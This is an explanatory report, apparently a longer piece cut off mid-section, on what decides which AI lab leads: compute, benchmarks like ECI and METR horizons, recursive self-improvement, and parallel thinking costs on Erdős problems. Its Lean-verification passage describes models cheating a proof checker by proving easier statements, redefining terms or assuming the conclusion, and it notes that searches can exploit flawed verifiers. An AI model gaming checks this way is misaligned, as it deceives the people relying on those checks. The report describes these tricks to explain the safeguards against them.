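# Parallel thinking, recursive self-improvement and industrial scale: what decides which AI lab leads

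## What AI labs compete with, and three accounts of who wins

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest measured capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Their rivals include Meta and SpaceX (whose AI arm makes the Grok models) in the United States, and DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai in China. These companies sell access to their models by subscription or by the token (a fragment of text). They compete for researchers, data and customers, and spend much of their money on computing power, or compute, which can be measured in operations, chips or megawatts.

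People in the industry give three accounts of how one lab could pull ahead. AI might speed up its own development, so a small lead compounds. The company with the largest data centres might outbuild everyone. Or the cheapest producer of useful AI work might out-earn its rivals and then outspend them.

### Three uses of compute

The final training run is the long computation that produces the model a lab releases. The experiments that come before it include smaller trial runs, tests of new ideas, and models that are never released. Inference is running a finished model, for customers or for the lab's own staff.

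*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three AI companies. Final runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller firms whose stock-market filings disclose the totals. To estimate what a run cost, Denain and Wu divided its number of operations by the rate at which the chips actually perform them, then multiplied the resulting hours by a rental price. These percentages are shares of spending. The final runs' share of operations is probably somewhat higher, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

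AI labs used to spend money on inference mostly to serve customers. They now also spend it on research, because researchers hand work to agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 put the median researcher's use of agents at $2,400 a day, based on the prices OpenAI charges customers.

### How compute turns into capability

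Two quantities set how capable a newly trained model is. One is the compute that goes into training. The other is algorithmic efficiency, which is high when a lab needs little compute to reach a given capability. Researchers often multiply the two:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

A lab that triples its training compute and quadruples its efficiency has twelve times the effective compute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has claimed that individual labs become roughly four times as efficient each year, according to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*. The newsletter attributes this gain mostly to many small improvements in model design, training data and software rather than to grand discoveries. Labs find these improvements by running experiments, so more compute raises capability through both bigger training runs and better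 methods.

Returns to compute diminish. In Hyperdimensional's stylised example, a tenfold increase in compute raises a model's reliability from 90% to 99%, and the next tenfold increase raises it only to 99.9%. Greater efficiency can also substitute for more compute. Until GPT-5, OpenAI had trained each whole-numbered GPT generation with about 100 times as much compute as the last. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 broke this pattern. It used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 but was stronger.

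### Two yardsticks

Arguments about who leads lean on two measures. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests. Single benchmarks don't last: within one to three years the best models score near the top and the test no longer separates them. The index gets round this by fitting an S-shaped curve to each benchmark:

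expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and a its steepness. Epoch AI estimates all three together, so two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared if other models' results link those benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The index has the same faults as the benchmarks it combines. Developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks, and Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do so more aggressively. The scores may therefore understate the gap between open and closed models. A specialised model can also score low and still excel in its field. The AI lab Google DeepMind funded the paper on the method, though Epoch owns the index and runs it independently.

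Lewis (2026) raises a deeper objection in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has a true interval scale, on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement. Epoch designed the ECI so that ten points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that is a property of the statistical model, and nobody can check it against capability itself. The objection hardly matters for ranking labs, but it matters a good deal for any claim that progress has "doubled in speed", because such claims compare slopes.

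The other measure is the 50% time horizon from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it is calculated. METR pays professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks and times them. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks near that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon doesn't measure how long a model can work unattended, and agents usually finish tasks much faster than people do.

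*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This trend is more reliable than any single estimate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The estimates are this uncertain because there are too few hard tasks. In the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 31 of 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR calls readings above 16 hours unreliable.

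Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and says that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about real work, because its tasks are contrived and its human sample is small and biased. One of the measure's developers partly answers this in a January 2026 note for METR. The tasks vary in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so even sizeable errors in the human times barely change the long-run doubling rate. But the developer also concedes that most of the longer tasks have no human timings. This weakens the evidence on whether progress has sped up lately, which is the question people most want to use it for.

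Measurements from work inside the labs are lower. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam estimates horizons at the stricter standard of 80% success. He puts OpenAI's at about 16 minutes, after adjusting it upward for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and Google's at about nine. Horizons extrapolated from the ECI are more than 30 times longer. Some of that gap depends on whose working time is used to measure a task's length, since a specialist who knows the code can be up to ten times faster than a contractor new to it. The rest is probably because work inside the labs is messier.

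METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

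### The self-improvement account

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems contribute to the making of better AI systems, which then contribute more. As an argument about competition it needs three premises:

1. AI can do much of the work of AI research.
2. The resulting loop is strong enough to accelerate progress.
3. The gain stays with the lab that has it.

The lab furthest along in automating its research therefore pulls away from the others. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes how a lab hands coding and experiments to its AI, gets its next model sooner as a result, and then hands that model more of the work.

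The argument for premise 1 is that most AI research is more ordinary than it sounds. Hyperdimensional divides it into finding optimisations, designing and running experiments, and writing software, much of which is engineering that models already do well. Models are poor at proposing research directions worth pursuing, but Hyperdimensional argues that they may not need to do this if one good human researcher can direct many automated junior researchers.

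Premise 2 is harder to settle, because more researchers do not guarantee proportionally more discoveries. Hyperdimensional describes a hypothetical lab with 1,000 technical staff, 800 of them looking for efficiency gains within current methods. Automating that search might increase the yearly gain tenfold if the field is full of easy improvements that nobody has had time to find. It might only double the gain, or raise it by a fifth, if the humans were already finding most of the available improvements.

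AI can speed up research without making the acceleration self-sustaining, which would mean that progress kept speeding up even if human labour and compute stopped growing. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the self-improvement loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. METR and Naam can both be right, because AI may make research faster while progress still depends on growing budgets. A lab needs only this weaker kind of acceleration to gain on its rivals, provided that they do not get the same boost.

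The strongest evidence against this account would come from comparing two labs with similar compute, one where AI does most of the research and one where it does little. If their models improved equally fast for a year or two, premise 2 would be hard to defend.

### The industrial-scale account

Here the advantage lies in chips, buildings and electricity:

1. Capability keeps rising with compute.
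2. Rivals cannot build as much.
3. Ideas spread, so hardware is what differs.

If these hold, the largest builder ends up with the best models even when its researchers are no better than anyone else's.

Premise 1 is compatible with diminishing returns. Even if each further step in capability costs ten times as much as the last, the company that can pay for one more step than its rivals is still ahead. The premise also doesn't require ever larger final training runs, since a company that builds more compute can use the extra for experiments or inference.

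Labs can rent computing capacity as well as build it, which complicates premise 2. OpenAI has relied on capacity from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI also notes that SpaceX rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete with its own models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and a rival with enough money might be able to rent some of the rest. A lab can therefore compete without owning its compute if it has access on acceptable terms, but an owner that is also a competitor may not offer those terms indefinitely.

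Denain and Wu tried a rough test of premise 3, but it was inconclusive. If followers learn from frontier labs which ideas work, they should be able to skip many experiments and spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax's share fits that prediction, but Z.ai's does not. MiniMax's result also depends on including its video models. Without them, its share falls to about 12%, close to OpenAI's.

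The account would be less plausible if a lab with a small fraction of the largest builder's compute matched that builder's best models release after release. A single match could be due to luck or to distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs.

### The unit-economics account

Unit economics are the revenue and cost attached to each unit sold, which here may be a token, a task or a customer. The argument starts from the fact that someone has to pay for all this compute:

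1. Demand for AI work keeps growing.
2. Labs must fund compute from revenue or investors.
3. The lowest cost per useful task attracts that money.

The cheapest producer can therefore afford the next and larger round of compute, and its advantage grows with each round.

The word "useful" matters in premise 3 because customers also pay for failed attempts. A customer who pays $1 for an attempt that works half the time spends $2 on average per finished task. At 60 cents an attempt and a success rate of one in five, the average is $3, not counting the time spent finding the failures. A more capable model can therefore be cheaper to use even if its tokens cost more. Labs have begun to advertise this way. In its *GPT‑5.6* (2026) announcement, OpenAI promised better performance per dollar and fewer tokens, alongside higher scores.

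Premise 3 is also the weakest. Some buyers will pay almost anything for the best model, because a mistake costs them more than the tokens do. Investors may also fund a loss-making lab for years if they expect it to dominate later. The account would be wrong about what attracts capital if most money kept going to labs whose cost per useful task was clearly higher than a competitor's.

### Where parallel thinking comes in

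Parallel thinking means having a model make many attempts at one problem at once, then choosing or combining the results. It lets a lab get better answers by using more inference compute, without training a new model.

In the self-improvement account, parallel thinking is how a lab gets from one automated researcher to thousands. In the industrial-scale account, it gives the owner of a large fleet of chips another way to turn hardware into capability. In unit economics, it is first a cost, because a hundred attempts use about a hundred times the tokens of one. A lab recovers that cost only when the better answer is worth at least as much as the extra tokens.

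The value of parallel attempts depends heavily on the verifier, the check that picks good answers out of many. Software tests and proof checkers do this with little effort for code and mathematics, but no comparable check exists for choosing research questions. Parallel attempts also help less when each step depends on the last. METR makes this distinction when it measures task length. It counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could divide them up, but counts debugging a complex system as one long task.

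A chip that is running extra attempts can't be used for experiments, training or paying customers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that once AI does the research at a leading company, the company would use only 5–10% of its compute to run the AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. If that is roughly right, labs will have more ideas than they have the compute to test.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an attempt to put these costs on one scale. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher produce the same improvement, counting wages, experiments and inference. Below that budget, the agent gives better value, so whether it is worth running many automated researchers depends partly on what each improvement costs. METR tested six models on a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, and their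 horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

### Combining the accounts, and what "winning" means

A lab could benefit from all three mechanisms at once. Cheap, useful products bring in revenue, which pays for data centres. The data centres run experiments and automated researchers, and the resulting discoveries make the products even cheaper.

The accounts conflict on whether a lab can keep its discoveries to itself. Self-improvement gives a lasting advantage only if it can, whereas the industrial-scale account assumes that discoveries leak. Both accounts can be partly true, since some methods are easier to copy than others. The outcome then depends on whether a lab finds new ideas faster than its old ones reach competitors.

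People also mean different things by winning. The plainest meaning is having the best model, which may not be one that customers can buy. METR's Anthropic investigation, for example, covered three internal models that the company had not released. Winning can also mean earning the most revenue, and a lab could achieve that with a slightly weaker model that costs less or reaches more customers.

The most demanding sense of leading is having a lead that nobody can close. Suppose two labs each gain 15 ECI points a year and one is 5 points ahead. The follower stays four months behind indefinitely, a disadvantage it can survive. If the leader's pace doubles to 30 points a year while the follower's stays the same, the gap after a year is 20 points, or sixteen months of the follower's progress, and growing. The lead becomes permanent only if the follower can't speed up by copying, hiring or spending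 more.

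## Parallel thinking: many attempts at one problem

A reasoning model writes out a chain of intermediate steps before it answers. A lab can put more compute into a problem by letting that chain run longer, which researchers call serial scaling. Parallel thinking, or parallel scaling, divides the compute among many separate chains instead.

Separate attempts run in parallel finish much sooner than one long chain with the same total number of tokens, and a wrong turn in one doesn't affect the others. But they can't correct each other, whereas a later step in a long chain can correct an earlier mistake. OpenAI's fastest setting for GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, produces up to 300 tokens a second, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI wants $500 a month for ChatGPT now* (2026). At that speed, a chain of a million tokens takes almost an hour, while ten chains of 100,000 tokens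 each, run in parallel, take under six minutes.

### Four methods

Majority voting is the simplest method. The system runs N attempts and returns the most common final answer. Counting the votes takes almost no compute, so the total is about N times that of a single attempt, and the user waits for the slowest attempt to finish. Voting needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. It is little use for essays or proofs, because no two will be the same.

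Best-of-N uses a verifier instead of a count. The verifier scores every attempt, and the system returns the one with the highest score or any that passes. This requires N attempts and N checks, and the user waits for the slowest attempt and its check. Running the attempts one at a time and stopping at the first success uses fewer attempts on average, but the wait is far longer. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the check is reliable, running up to 100 in sequence uses about 43 on average, while running them simultaneously always uses 100.

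A model can also read all the attempts and write a new answer from them. The new answer can be right even if every attempt was wrong, for example when one attempt has the first half right and another the second. The model can also discard a correct attempt. The user waits for the slowest attempt and then for the model to write the new answer. Ten attempts of 20,000 tokens each cost $10 to write at GPT-6 Astra's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, and another $2 to read back at $10 per million input tokens. According to Engadget's *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you*, OpenAI doubles the input rate for requests above 272,000 tokens, so reading twenty such attempts would cost $8 instead of $4.

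In the last method, a coordinating model splits a task into parts, gives each part to a separate agent and combines their results. This is parallel thinking only in a loose sense, because the agents don't all attempt the same thing. The bill covers the planning, all the parts, the background material each agent has to read and the work of combining the results. The user waits for the planning, the slowest part and the combining.

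A job split into parts may also fail if any one part is wrong, whereas repeated attempts at the whole job need only one success. If a job has ten parts and each independently comes out right 95% of the time, all ten come out right only about 60% of the time. The coordinator can raise that rate by checking the parts and sending the bad ones back.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p. It then fails with probability 1 − p, and N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. So:

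chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 2% and N = 100, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%. A model that almost always fails on a single attempt can therefore solve most problems if it gets 100 attempts. The gains shrink as N grows. The chance of at least one success is 18% with ten attempts and 64% with fifty, but going from 100 to 200 only raises it from 87% to 98%. Rarer successes also need proportionally more attempts. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, reaching 87% takes about 20,000 attempts.

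This calculation assumes every problem has the same p, but p varies across real problems. Suppose half the problems have p = 4% and the other half have p = 0, so the average is still 2%. A hundred attempts solve about 98% of the first half and none of the second, for a total of about 49% instead of 87%. For a given average p, any variation between problems lowers the share solved.

In practice, the chance of success varies widely between problems. In January 2026, a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, showed success rates of 1% to 2%. The successes clustered on the easier problems, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Putting that 1% or 2% into the formula would therefore not predict how many problems a thousand attempts would solve.

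If every attempt shares the same blind spot, p, the chance that one attempt solves the problem, is effectively zero. More samples from the same model won't help, but a different model, a new tool or a hint might, by raising p.

### Recognising the right answer

The formula counts a problem as solved if at least one attempt is correct, a measure researchers call pass@N. But a user wants one answer, and an attempt picked at random is correct 2% of the time, whether there are ten attempts or ten thousand.

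Voting gets round this only when the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and its most common wrong answer 30% of the time. With enough votes, the right answer will almost always win, but if the percentages are reversed, the wrong answer will. Accuracy on a set of problems therefore rises towards the share for which the model's most common answer is correct, then levels off. Pass@N can keep rising long after that, because it also counts rare correct answers that lose the vote.

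A verifier can pick out those rare successes, but it has to be very good. Suppose it passes every correct answer and also passes a fraction f of the wrong ones. Then:

share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + f(1 − p))

With p = 2% and f = 1%, about two-thirds of the accepted answers are right. On a harder problem with p = 0.1%, only 9% of the answers the same verifier accepts are right. The formula doesn't include N, so extra attempts produce more accepted answers without making each one more likely to be right. A harder problem therefore needs a stricter check. In practice the share of right answers can be even lower, because a large enough search will also find answers that exploit a flaw in the check.

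Mathematics has an unusually strict verifier in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, explain that even Lean needs several safeguards against a model that cheats. A model might prove a similar but easier statement, redefine a term so that the claim becomes trivial, or add the conclusion as an assumption. Their checker compares the submitted statement with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's standard axioms and replays the whole proof in isolation.

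Formal checking can also take a lot of work. When an OpenAI model settled a well-known Erdős conjecture about distances between points, the written proof was 18 pages long. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to build up a deep result that Lean's library lacked.

### What companies sell

Google's Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini models, generates many ideas at once and revises or merges them before answering, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think rolling out now for Google AI Ultra* (2025). Google used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to teach the model to use the extra lines of reasoning. The next version, Gemini 3 Deep Think, usually takes a few minutes to answer, according to 9to5Google's *Google rolling out Gemini 3 Deep Think to AI Ultra* (2025).

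The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think* lists Google's scores from February 2026. Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. On MMMU-Pro, which tests reasoning about images, Deep Think scored 81.5% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 81.0%. The large gap on ARC-AGI-2 doesn't isolate the effect of parallel attempts, because Deep Think also thinks for longer and Google had just upgraded it.

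Deep Think comes with Google's AI Ultra subscription. The News International's *Google brings its most powerful AI model to paying subscribers* puts the price at $100 a month, and Google cut the price of its top tier from $250 to $200 in May (Google, 2026). 9to5Google reports that Google now limits use by compute instead of the number of prompts, and that users reach the limit sooner with Deep Think.

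OpenAI said in 2025 that GPT-5 Pro used parallel compute, but it isn't clear whether GPT-6 Pro, which runs on GPT-6 Astra, works the same way. The best evidence that a Pro setting improves results is from January 2026, when Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The Pro version solved 31% and the highest ordinary setting solved 17%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. Epoch had to run the Pro tests by hand through the ChatGPT website, so the conditions may have differed.

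OpenAI limits use of the Pro setting. Its $200 monthly plan allowed 200 GPT-6 Pro messages a week in September 2026, and Digital Trends reported that OpenAI would cut this to 100 when it introduced a $500 plan. Developers paid $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra at launch. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, costs $8 and $40 for the same amounts, according to the price tracker ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026). xAI launched Grok 4 Heavy, in which several agents work on one problem and compare their results, in July 2025 at $300 a month.

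Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, sells the splitting method as Agent Swarm. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K2.5, claims most powerful open-weight model* describes a coordinator that creates up to 100 agents and finishes up to 4.5 times as fast as one agent. In Moonshot's demonstration, the model assigned a separate agent to each of 100 niches to find its top three YouTube creators, but few tasks are so easy to divide.

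Moonshot found that a coordinator tends to do things one at a time, even when it has spare agents. Moonshot's training method therefore rewards parallel work at first and later shifts the reward towards the quality of the result. The next version, Kimi K2.6, could run 300 agents of up to 4,000 steps each, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight Kimi K2.6 takes on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6*. Kimi K3, from July 2026, costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* gives an average cost of about $0.94 per task.

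Google previewed a similar feature, /swarm, alongside its Gemini 4 Carbon model in November 2026. One prompt starts a team of agents in which Carbon plans and audits the work while faster models build and test it. Mynavi News' *Google最上位AI「Gemini 4 Carbon」を一般提供* (2026) reports that Google demonstrated the feature with a 3D game that runs in a browser. Carbon launched at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, with both prices doubling on 1 December. Google's team warns that parallel agents use up a subscriber's quota much faster than ordinary chat.

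Scores for the underlying models are weak evidence of how well their swarms perform, and some of the scores conflict. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers* gives Carbon 59 on a composite index, GPT-6 Astra 57, Kimi K3.1 Pro 46 and Grok 4.7 34. Yet *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro ahead of Astra on what appears to be the same index. A buyer would learn more from comparing a swarm with a single agent given the same number of tokens.

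### One long run or ten short ones

Such a comparison exists for repeated attempts, but not for swarms. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested how models perform with far more inference compute than benchmarks usually allow. Most of the researchers work at the AI Security Institute, the British government body that evaluates AI models. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks, and added earlier results from two sets of cybersecurity tasks.

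Each run on the five main benchmarks had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens. When a run outgrew the model's working memory, the model summarised its earlier steps and carried on. It could submit up to 999 answers, but a separate model ended any run that kept repeating the same answer. Every model made five runs at each task with no feedback and five in which it learned whether each answer was correct, which amounts to having a perfect verifier.

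Longer runs helped on some benchmarks and hardly at all on others. Raising the token budget from one million to ten million added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath. Raising it from 64,000 to five million added about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. On SWE-Bench Pro, where models repair real software, almost doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points.

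Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where further submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, compared with 9 when it wasn't told. Feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success on FrontierMath, TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) or HealthBench (medical conversations). On FrontierMath and HealthBench, models usually produced no new ideas after the first few answers, and from then on feedback could not help them.

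McFadyen and colleagues then held the total budget fixed and compared one long run with ten runs, each a tenth as long. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total tokens at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
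| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Ten short runs did much better on the two benchmarks where the model only answers a question. On the other three, it has to use tools and build on its own earlier work, and a tenth of the budget is often too little to make progress. For these tasks, a company with spare chips can't just replace a long run with many short ones. It has to make each run long enough before adding more, so the user has to wait.

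Newer models also gained less from the split on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, three of the newest did slightly worse with ten short runs than with one long one. This is weak evidence of a trend, since it comes from six models and only twelve FrontierMath tasks. But it suggests that better models make more use of a single long chain, which would reduce the value of independent restarts.

The table also overstates the benefit of parallel attempts, because it assumes that someone can identify the one good run in ten. Users of a medical chatbot have no way to check which answer is good. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer a model submitted without feedback, results fell on most benchmarks. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the answers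 recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

### What failed attempts cost

The most striking successes of heavy inference are in mathematics, but companies rarely say how many attempts failed. In August 2026, OpenAI announced results on ten open problems. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success. OpenAI disclosed neither the number of those problems nor the cost. Without that number, nobody can work out p, because an announcement looks the same whether one attempt in three succeeded or one in a thousand.

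Epoch AI built FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them as the most interesting and difficult ones available. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of inference and 72 hours, and must produce a Lean proof or disproof without human help.

Epoch published results for five models on 1 September. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, at $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Including failures, the cost was about $10,000 per solution. Epoch had initially priced Astra's work at another model's lower rates, so its attempts actually ran to about $550. Astra disproved a third conjecture at $405 in the same run, but Adamczewski and Bloom excluded it as over budget.

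Epoch made further attempts using the same model, often with more money or a different agent set-up. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures at a total cost of over $220,000.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (disproved) | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 (disproved) | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 (proved) | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 (proved) | 1 of 3 | $363 |
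| 571 (proved) | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total. Nearly all the rest of the money went to failed attempts, including 172 at 56 other conjectures that Astra never solved.

These results are a real example of the misleading average. Across the five solved conjectures and those 56, Astra succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or 7%. If each attempt had had a 7% chance of success, just over three attempts per conjecture would have solved about 13 conjectures. Astra solved five, because it succeeded every time on two, some of the time on three, and never on the rest. The extra attempts weren't a controlled experiment, but a gap this wide is hard to explain by differences in budget.

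It is harder to say whether many more attempts would solve the rest. If all 56 unsolved conjectures had the same chance of being solved per attempt, the 172 failed attempts would be consistent with a chance anywhere from zero to about 1.7%. At 1.7%, a hundred attempts at each would solve more than four-fifths of them, for about $1.7 million at $300 an attempt. At zero, those attempts would solve none. Probably some of the conjectures can be solved this way and others can't, and only further attempts can show which.

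By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by other approaches, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs, all produced by an internal model. That model may have had a higher p, but OpenAI may also have run far more attempts.

A smaller test shows how much extra calls to the same model can cost. First Proof (2026), a non-profit that tests AI on research mathematics, set ten problems in October. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil is software that calls Astra many times, breaks problems into steps and checks the work. It solved nine for $1,888. The two additional solutions therefore cost more than $900 each, compared with about $5 for each of the original seven. That would be far too much to spend on homework, but little for a result that a mathematician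 has wanted for years. A system built on Kimi K3 cost about $2,000 and made major errors in all its answers, so heavy spending didn't make up for a weaker model.

### Turning attempts into training data

A lab can train its next model on successful attempts. It runs many attempts at each problem, keeps those that pass a check, and trains on them so that the model is more likely to produce such answers on the first try. Then it repeats this with harder problems. Reinforcement learning works similarly, making attempts that score well more likely and attempts that score badly less likely.

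A lab that needs 100 attempts to solve a problem has to make them only once. If training on the results raises the chance that an attempt succeeds on similar problems from 2% to 10%, 20 attempts will then work about as well as 100 did before, for every later user. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* credits this kind of learning with part of AI's rapid progress in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong and a model can learn from its mistakes. Five years ago, an OpenAI model scored 55% on a school arithmetic test, while children aged nine to twelve scored 60%.

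The method should work best on problems that the model solves sometimes. With p = 2% and 16 attempts per problem, about 28% of problems yield at least one success to learn from. At p = 0 none do, and Astra's 172 failures left no finished proof to train on. Problems that the model always solves don't help either, because it has nothing left to learn from them. As the model improves, its old exercises become too easy, so the lab needs a steady supply of new problems that it solves only sometimes.

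Errors in the check do more damage here than in a single answer. In the earlier example of a hard problem and a verifier that passes 1% of wrong answers, nine in ten accepted answers were wrong. A model trained on them would learn to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Checking only the final answer also lets through bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Lean prevents this by checking every step.

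Training on successes can also make attempts more alike. If one approach usually works, the model learns to favour it, and many attempts may repeat the same idea. That would raise the success rate of a single attempt but reduce the benefit of making many. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained less from parallel attempts, which could be because their attempts are more alike or simply because they solve more problems on the first try. In a preliminary reading, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among Astra's six disproofs of conjecture 74, so its attempts had kept some variety.

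The loop is fastest where checking is automatic. Elsewhere, its speed is limited by the people or experiments that do the checking. First Proof needed thirty experts and two days to grade five systems on ten problems, and a lab can't repeat that for every batch of training data.

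## Recursive self-improvement and the condition for it to accelerate

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design even better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits the phrase's popularity to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who used it in the 2000s and may have coined it.

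People now use "recursive self-improvement" in conflicting ways. In the loosest sense, it means that a technology contributes to its own improvement, which is true of almost every technology. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic use it only for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Other writers use it for improvement that accelerates, whether or not people still take part. If a lab's agents write most of the code while its researchers choose the experiments, the lab has recursive self-improvement in the loosest sense but not in Favaro and Clark's. An executive who announces that it has begun may therefore mean that AI has fully automated its own improvement, or only that it contributes.

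### Four ideas behind one phrase

A feedback loop exists when a system's output later becomes one of its inputs. Engineers use computers to design better computer chips, and AI labs use language models to write training data for newer models. These loops don't guarantee that progress will accelerate. Chip designers' computers have improved for decades, yet the industry has needed more and more research effort to keep improving chips at a steady rate.

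Research is automatable when AI working alone can make improvements at least as good as human researchers can, at the same cost. An agent that finds the same training speed-up as a human team but at ten times the cost doesn't meet this condition. A lab that reaches this point may still employ human researchers, because of regulation or because organisations change slowly.

Acceleration is self-sustaining if it continues without added staff or chips. For example, a lab might freeze its headcount and data centres and still see its algorithmic efficiency double in twelve months, then in nine, then in seven. If each doubling instead takes longer than the last, the lab's earlier pace depended on hiring and building.

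Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as capability reaching infinity in a finite time. This would happen if each doubling took three-quarters as long as the one before. If the first doubling took two months, infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total. Progress can also accelerate without exploding, for instance if the doubling time shrinks towards six months but never goes below it. The strict definition is a mathematical idealization, since nothing physical becomes infinite. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, use the term more loosely, for a rapid increase in AI capabilities.

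### Why full automation isn't enough

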